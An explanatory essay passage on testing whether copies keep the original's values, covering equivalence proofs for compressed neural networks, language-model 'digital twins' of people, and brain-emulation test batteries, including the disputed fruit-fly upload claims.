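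Top-1 equivalence also tends to be false over a wide range of inputs, since pruning a network always changes some of its answers. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose requiring agreement only where the original gives its answer at least a chosen probability. For dilemmas, the rule might be that the copy must prefer "tell" whenever the original gives "tell" a probability of at least 90%. The copy could then differ from the original on near-ties but not on firm choices. Teuber and colleagues proved claims of this kind for small networks, with at most 80 units in a layer, that classify sprays of particles at CERN.

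### How large a network a proof can cover

The 2021 paper on path enumeration mentions an early method's result on two digit-reading networks with 84 units in total. By 2024, Teuber and colleagues had tested their tool on networks with three layers of 1,024 units. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) compared pruned image classifiers with an original that had five layers of 2,048 units, or about 23 million weights. These pairs seem to be among the largest so far, but even a small modern language model has dozens of times as many weights. Their tool also doesn't yet handle transformers, the design behind most language models.

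The guarantees cover only limited changes to a given image, in this case to 30 of its pixels. Li and colleagues' own method also guarantees similar outputs for 99.99% of those changes, not all. That may be enough for ordinary errors, but an input chosen by a deceiver could easily be in the remaining 0.01%.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proves claims about individual circuits, the parts of a transformer that carry out one task. In a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The proof covers 1,280 prompts and applies to a circuit that Somani partly rebuilt, because attempts to verify the circuits found in the trained model had failed.

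Testers can check much larger models when both copies have the same weights. In *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026) compared two programs that run the same model, for models with up to 12 billion weights. Their tool finds intermediate results that match and looks for a general rule to explain each match, such as that one program stores a table of weights with its rows and columns swapped. Checking the largest model took just under six minutes. The tool proved 64 of the 86 rules it used and only tested the other 22 on random inputs, so the result is not a complete proof. It also found eight previously unknown faults, including settings that one program ignored. A tester could use it to check an exact copy on new serving software, but it isn't designed for a quantized copy, whose intermediate results differ from the original's.

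### From outputs to values

Suppose that someone eventually proves a bound for a 4-bit copy of a large language model: whatever text comes before, its next-token distribution never differs from the original's by more than 0.001 in total variation. Small differences can add up as each model continues from its own words. Over a 300-token reply, the bound would still allow the two models' rates of advising telling to differ by up to

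1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26 percentage points

Keeping the difference within 2 points would require a bound of about 0.00007 per token.

A proof that covers a narrower range of inputs also needs an exact description of those inputs. This is possible for "all images within a certain distance of this one", but "all dilemmas in which loyalty conflicts with a child's safety" is too vague. Measuring distance is little help with text, because a small change can reverse the case, as when "he has stopped driving" becomes "he has not stopped driving". Someone therefore has to decide which situations matter and which differences in wording amount to different advice. The proof depends on those decisions, so even a valid proof can leave out the situations where the copy's priorities have changed.

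A lookup table could give the same output as the original mind for every possible input, so even a proof that the outputs always match would not distinguish a table from a mind. The proof would still satisfy a dispositionalist, who thinks that values are dispositions to behave in certain ways. Someone who thinks that values are inner causes would also want evidence that similar internal states produce the choices in the original and the copy. For example, they might test whether strengthening the representation of loyalty has the same effect on the advice each gives.

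## Checking a copy of a person

A tester who doubts a result about a language model can usually ask the original more questions. This is harder with a person because she gets tired, changes her mind and eventually dies, and nobody can save a version of her to question later.

A builder can try to copy a person by giving a language model records of what the person said and did, or by rebuilding the brain that produced those records. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call the first a simulation and the second an emulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

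### Comparing software with a person's file

Martine Rothblatt, the entrepreneur behind the Terasem Movement, proposed an early test of the first kind of copy. Volunteers store personal records and answers to psychological questions in a "mindfile", which future software that Rothblatt calls "mindware" would turn into a working mind. Psychologists would compare the person's file with the software, spending 25 hours on assessment before the software runs and 25 hours after.

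Fifty hours of assessment could hardly settle Rothblatt's hypothesis, which is about consciousness. The plan is also flawed as a test of values, because the psychologists check the software against the same file it was built from. If a woman's file never shows how she treats a friend who has betrayed her, the software has to make up a response, and the psychologists have nothing to compare it with. The builders could partly fix this by withholding some of the file from the software, such as her last two years of messages, and checking whether it makes the choices recorded there. Even then, the test would cover only situations she had faced.

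### Asking experts to find the real answer

While the original is alive, testers can collect new answers from them to compare with the copy's. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Experts on his work then tried to pick out his answer from each set of five.

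The experts answered correctly 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected about 80%. On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the machine's answers than Dennett's own.

This result is impressive for an old model, but it's weak evidence that the model shared Dennett's views, let alone his values. The experts were looking for the answer that sounded most like him, so a model could pass by copying his style while getting his position wrong. Dennett himself could fail by saying something he had never said before. A test of values should first remove the style, for example by having someone restate every answer in plain words, and then ask the judges which choice the original would have made.

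Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, separates two questions that such tests can confuse: whether the copy resembles this particular person, and whether it resembles a human being at all. A convincing fictional character passes the second test and has nobody to resemble in the first. Brunet also proposes a score for judges who see pairs of answers and pick the real one:

indiscernibility = 1 − |2 × (share of correct picks) − 1|

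If strangers trying to tell the copy from the original are right half the time, the score is 1, but if the person's wife is right 75% of the time, it is 0.5. The score therefore depends on the copy, the judge and the procedure, so testers should report the lowest score as well as the average. If even one judge can reliably tell the two apart, they differ, though she may be noticing a difference in their jokes rather than their values.

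### What an accuracy of 85% means

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared people's answers directly with those of their copies, without using judges. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The researchers put each transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The people and their copies then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later, the people answered again.

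The copies matched 68.85% of the people's answers. That may sound poor, but the people themselves repeated only 81.25%, which gives a noise floor. Park and colleagues therefore divide one figure by the other:

normalised accuracy = (share of answers the copy matches)/(share the person repeats) = 68.85/81.25 ≈ 0.85

The copy's normalised accuracy of 0.85 isn't the share of the person it captured, because random guessing would score 0.33 by matching about 27% of the answers. A model given only a person's age, race, gender and political ideology scored 0.71, which means it matched about 58%. The interview raised the match from 58% to 69%, and a perfect copy would be expected to reach about 81%. By this measure, the interview closed just under half of the gap that the demographic facts left.

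Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1 for an unfaithful copy. If a woman advises telling a friend's secret 60% of the time, a copy that always advises telling will match her answers 60% of the time, while she matches her own only 52% of the time, so the copy scores 1.15. A better standard, which Brunet calls climate fidelity, is to match the range of responses a person might give and how likely each one is. Measuring that range requires asking the person the same question repeatedly, and remembering the question can affect their later answers.

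### How much of the copy is the person

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies on people who had already answered over 500 questions. "Digital twin" is the usual name for a model built from such answers. The studies had 164 outcomes, on subjects from politics and privacy to hiring algorithms, and the twins had not seen any of the people's new answers. The researchers varied how much the model knew about each person:

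| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---:|---:|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, where error is measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. A model given no information about anyone scored almost as well as one given 500 answers, because most people's answers are fairly close to the average.

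The correlation is more informative. For each question, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. An average correlation of 0.20 means that the twins captured little of what distinguishes one person from another. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they compared each person's answers with the copy's across many questions. Nearly everyone rates honesty above wealth, so a model that gave typical answers would do well on that measure, even though it could not predict which of two sisters cares more about honesty. Anyone who claims that a copy preserves a person's values should report both correlations.

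Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins, which were too alike, relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, had ideological biases and were more rational than people. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested newer models and found the same gap between accuracy and correlation. Accuracy on 17 tasks was between 67.8% and 72.0%, but most correlations for single items were below 0.30. The twins also scored too low for people with high scores and too high for people with low scores, so a copy of someone with unusual values will tend to have more ordinary ones.

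Better models and richer records have since reduced the problem. Park and colleagues repeated their work with Claude Opus 5.5 and gave the paper a new title, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. For 200 participants, they compared each copy with the person and with a generic simulation that knew nothing about anybody:

| Copy built from | Matches the generic simulation | Matches the person |
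|---|---:|---:|
| Demographic facts | 75% | 61% |
| Interview and survey answers | 64% | 73% |

Copies built from demographic facts answered more like the model with no personal records than like the people they represented, while copies built from more detailed records answered more like the people. Those people repeated 80% of their own answers. The same comparison would work for any copy of a person, because it needs only one extra run of the model without the personal records.

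The paper also reports that the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for another four. For the remaining half, the model had to rely on what similar people usually think. A copy might well answer such questions correctly, but it would have no way of knowing if this particular person were an exception.

### Where copies of people do worst

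Surveys measure the values people state. The closest these studies come to measuring the values people act on is a set of economic games with real money, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1. The copies built from interviews missed the person's choice by 0.28 on average, and the copies built from demographic facts missed by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everybody would also have missed by 0.28. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

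A two-hour interview about a person's life therefore did not measurably improve predictions of that person's generosity. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is involved. The copies also leaned towards the choice that earns the most money, and richer records did not reduce this tendency.

Zhang and Ma report a similar failure in a vaccine scenario designed to reveal omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than harm from not acting. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but among twins built with five different models, only 0.2% to 9.4% refused. Reluctance to cause harm oneself is arguably a moral priority, and a copy that drops it has replaced the person's values with the model's, even though many economists would call the twins' choice the better one.

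A builder who wants to preserve a person's values should therefore collect the person's choices as well as opinions on the subjects most relevant to those values. In Zhang and Ma's tests of personality, using only the information most relevant to the traits being tested worked nearly as well as using everything they had on the person.

### Levels of success for a brain emulation

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute published a roadmap for whole-brain emulation in 2008, with a scale of success that researchers still use:

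| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parts list and complete scan | An inventory of the brain's components, and a detailed scan of one brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A map that combines the two |
| 3 | Functional emulation | Activity typical of a brain, such as sleeping and waking states |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning found in the species |
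| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than like any other brain's |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular person's role |
| 6b | Mental state emulation | The same kind of conscious experience |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

A healthy human emulation at level 4 would have human values, but not necessarily those of any particular person. Level 5 is the first level that concerns an individual, and it requires only that the emulation resemble the original more than anyone else does. An emulation that chose differently from the original in 30% of dilemmas would meet this standard if the most similar other person differed in 40%, but few people would say it had kept the original's values.

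Level 6a comes closer, because in the limiting case people who knew the original can't tell the emulation's responses from hers. Luke Muehlhauser chose this level when he interviewed the neuroscientist Randal Koene for MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), to set aside questions of consciousness. A test of values can also set them aside if values are dispositions to choose. In *From Structure to Self* (2025), Koene argues that for medical uses an emulation must also preserve a subjective sense of self, and that the right tests depend on one's assumptions about the mind.

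A tester can compare an emulation's internal structure with the original's, as well as its behavior, which is a large advantage over a digital twin. This is possible because the emulation's parts are supposed to correspond to known parts of the original, much as a quantized model's parts correspond to those of the full-precision model.

### Test batteries for an emulation

Linssen and Koene propose testing at both levels. Tests of the network compare how often neurons fire, how the gaps between their signals vary, which neurons fire together and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests clearly reveal some faults. For example, software advances an emulation in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons begin to fire in unison when they shouldn't.

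To check behaviour, they suggest using standard psychological tests. These include mazes, memory for sequences of letters, and the Stroop test, in which a person might see the word "red" printed in green and have to name the ink colour. Personal tests could check particular memories or professional skills. The emulation should match the original's results rather than score highly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

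Most of these tests measure skill, and an emulation could recall its wedding day and solve every maze but no longer care about its wife. Linssen and Koene mention tests of prosocial behaviour and spirituality, but a tester concerned mainly with values would have to add much more, including dilemmas, games with real stakes and tasks in which keeping a promise means giving something up.

Even a comprehensive battery of tests has been called necessary but not sufficient for judging a copy's fidelity. Researchers don't agree on which tests are needed or what scores are good enough, and nobody can yet read the meaning of most neural signals. Small errors may also matter more than they seem to. Automated reconstruction of a brain misses some connections between neurons. Memories probably depend on those connections, so the omissions could erase or distort some memories, and no battery of tests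 could be used to check every memory.

### Why being uploaded could change a person's goals

Even if the scan and the emulation are excellent, the emulation may give different answers from the original. Linssen and Koene think that leaving a biological body behind could reasonably be expected to change a person's personality, needs, desires and goals. They see this as a reason to run the first battery of tests directly after the upload, under carefully defined conditions, so that the results reflect the new hardware more than the person's experiences since the upload.

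Some of the changes would come from new circumstances rather than new values. A cautious woman who learns that her operator makes nightly backups may agree to a dangerous experiment because she faces a smaller risk, even if she cares about her life as much as before. The tester can separate the two causes by holding the circumstances constant, for example by asking what she would do if she had her old body and no backup, or what a friend with an ordinary body should do.

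Brunet suggests testing a related conjecture about copies that an operator can save and reset. If a copy knows that the operator can undo the consequences of its choices, it may stop showing the caution and commitment of someone who has to live with them. Brunet distinguishes what the copy believes about resetting from what the operator can really do; only the belief could directly change the copy's behaviour.

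Early testing can miss faults that take time to appear. A living brain constantly forms and removes connections, and an emulation that handles this slightly wrongly could start with the right priorities and lose them over a year. The tester should repeat the tests later, but the original will no longer be there to show how she would have changed over the same year. The best available comparison may be how much people her age usually change, ideally people who have also been through something drastic.

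### Whether the brain needs its own body

Some people doubt that even a perfect emulation of the brain would keep a person's values, because the same brain behaves differently with different inputs. A steady supply of cocaine or alcohol, for example, can change what someone cares about. They argue that human love and loyalty partly reflect the needs of a creature that wants comfort and dies easily, and that a digital mind with neither trait would soon come to care about other things.

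Others reply that drugs change people by acting on their brains, so these examples support the idea that values depend on the brain. They add that people with lifelong paralysis are capable of love.

Paralysed people still care about others, which is good evidence that caring doesn't require control of one's limbs. It is much weaker evidence that caring doesn't require a body, since a paralysed person still has hormones, hunger and a heartbeat, and can still die. The two sides also seem to be talking about different times. A perfect emulation would by definition start with the original's dispositions, including her disposition to change when her inputs change, so the doubt is mostly about what the emulation would become later.

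Builders have to decide which inputs to supply to an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether it has to include the whole body, and list hormones among the signals that may need to reach the emulated brain. An emulation without stress hormones could be closer to the person on a drug nobody has ever taken than to a neutral version of her. If builders can simulate such signals, they can run the emulation with hormones at the person's usual levels, then remove one hormone at a time and repeat the dilemmas. The copy would have to include any hormone whose absence changes her choices.

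### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, posted a video of a simulated fruit fly walking, grooming itself and feeding. Soon afterwards Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The posts drew millions of views. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* gives the main objection. Linssen and Koene both belong to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation and so has a stake in what counts as success.

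According to Carboncopies, the demonstration worked roughly like this:

1. The simulated surroundings presented one thing at a time, such as dust, the smell of food or the food itself.
2. This activated the matching sensory neurons in a model of the fly's brain, built from a map of a real fly's connections.
3. The activity spread through the model to output neurons, which switched a command on or off.
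4. A separate model of the body, already programmed to walk and groom, carried out the command.

The movements that impressed viewers therefore came from the body model, and the brain model only selected them. The surroundings may also have been so simple that only one action made sense at each point. Carboncopies argues that a random signal, or a model of another animal's brain, could be made to look like a fly in the same way. The glowing neurons in the video came from another model, of the visual system, which engineers had trained on a task and doesn't represent any particular fly.

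Eon followed up with a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced A Virtual Embodied Fly*. According to Carboncopies, the company argues there are good reasons to find out how much of a brain's behaviour follows from its connections and their relative strengths alone. Carboncopies agrees and calls the demonstration a minimal test of that idea. The dispute is mainly over the word "upload", which suggests a copy of an individual.

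Carboncopies makes its point about random signals with a diagram and doesn't report testing it on Eon's software. It would be worth shuffling the connections in the brain model, leaving everything else alone, to see whether the fly still reaches its food. If it does, reaching the food is no evidence that the brain model is right. The same control would suit a human emulation whose speech passes through a language model, because fluent, kind answers might come from the language model regardless of what the emulated brain was doing.

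### A new map and a wave of demonstrations

On 3 September 2026, Google researchers announced a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). They made it with the Janelia research campus and other partners. The map includes the nerve cord that carries signals between the brain and the body, which makes it easier to connect a simulated brain to a simulated fly. Within days, people posted videos of the fly brain playing Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game of hitting blocks in time to music.

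Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these videos. Most of the demonstrations whose code he found lacked a full loop from sensing to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly acknowledged that it had overtrained on a single song and could not play others, so it barely used what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the map, or adjusted the connections until the fly succeeded. In those cases, the performance may come from the training and have little to do with the fly's own wiring.

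A map of connections also leaves out much of what a brain model needs. It shows how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not exactly how strong each one is, how long a signal takes or how each neuron responds. Mineault describes an earlier model by Philip Shiu and colleagues that gave every neuron the same properties and multiplied every connection count by the same number, which the researchers found by trial and error. The model still predicted some of the fly's feeding responses.

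That success may not carry over to people. Fly brains are very similar from one fly to the next, and their wiring accounts for much of what they do, so a model can behave like a fly without copying any individual. Learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex. One woman may be more loyal than her sister because of differences in connection strength that the map doesn't record.

### Practising on brains whose structure is known

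When a model of a real brain fails, researchers often can't tell whether the scan, the reconstruction or the theory was at fault, because nobody knows the right answer. According to Carboncopies (2025), there was still no validated working model of any brain, even among animals with only a few hundred neurons. Its Brain Emulation Challenge, still in preparation when it wrote this in December 2025, is an attempt to get round the problem:

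1. The organisers generate a synthetic brain in software, so they know every connection and how it works.
2. They produce the data that researchers would get by studying such a brain.
3. Researchers use only these data to build a working model.
4. The organisers compare the model with the synthetic brain and show where it went wrong.

This is like checking a test battery with planted changes, and it could work for values too. The organisers could make two synthetic brains that differ only in how they weigh food against danger, and see whether the reconstructions keep the difference. A method that loses this difference has little chance of preserving loyalty and honesty.

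Passing the challenge would be weaker evidence than failing it, because a synthetic brain contains only what its designers thought to include. If real brains store part of a person's character in chemistry that the designers left out, a method could score perfectly and still lose that part. The Aspirational Neuroscience programme addresses this with real tissue, offering $100,000 to the first team that decodes a non-trivial memory from a static map of connections. Nobody had won the prize by the end of 2025, and a person's priorities could well be harder to read than a single memory.

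### What to record before a destructive scan

Mapping a brain's connections in full detail currently means preserving the brain after death, cutting it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and photographing each one. By then, nobody can ask the original anything new, so every test of the emulation depends on what somebody recorded beforehand.

The behavioural record has to be large because people are inconsistent. If a person's choices in dilemmas are about as repeatable as the survey answers in Park and colleagues' study, even a perfect copy will disagree with her on about 19% of them. By the formula for paired dilemmas, showing that the copy's rate of telling secrets is within 2 percentage points of hers would take about 4,000 dilemmas, or over 130 hours at two minutes each. A tolerance of 5 points would take about 640 dilemmas, or 21 hours, which is demanding but possible. She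 should also answer some of the dilemmas again weeks later, in different moods, to measure how often her own answers change.

The builders need to divide this record before they start, because they will use some answers to adjust the emulation and others to choose between versions. Neither set can then serve as a fair final test, and nobody can collect more answers, so an independent person should keep a third set sealed for that test. Choosing between versions also raises a moral problem, because a rejected version might be a person too. Koene lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical issues.

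Recordings of the living brain have the same two uses. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that these recordings supply the firing rates and timing that researchers can't infer from connections alone, and provide a standard that the finished emulation has to match. Passive recordings are often not enough to settle how a model should work, so researchers also need to disturb the brain slightly and record its response. Ideally, they would do this while the person was weighing a promise against someone's safety, then put the emulation through the same dilemma.

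Present methods fall far short of that. The best electrodes record several thousand neurons at once, out of about 86 billion in a human brain. Brain scanners and electrodes on the scalp cover more of the brain but can't pick out single neurons. No one has individually recorded over 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. For the foreseeable future, testers could therefore compare the behaviour of a human emulation and its original in detail, but their brain activity only patchily.

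Some other preparations are much simpler. Doctors can record her hormone levels and medicines so that the builders know what her brain was used to. Friends and relatives can agree to act as judges. The person herself should write down how much change she will accept, and in which values, because after the scan only the emulation will be left to ask. She might be glad to become less quick-tempered, for example, but horrified to lose her faith.
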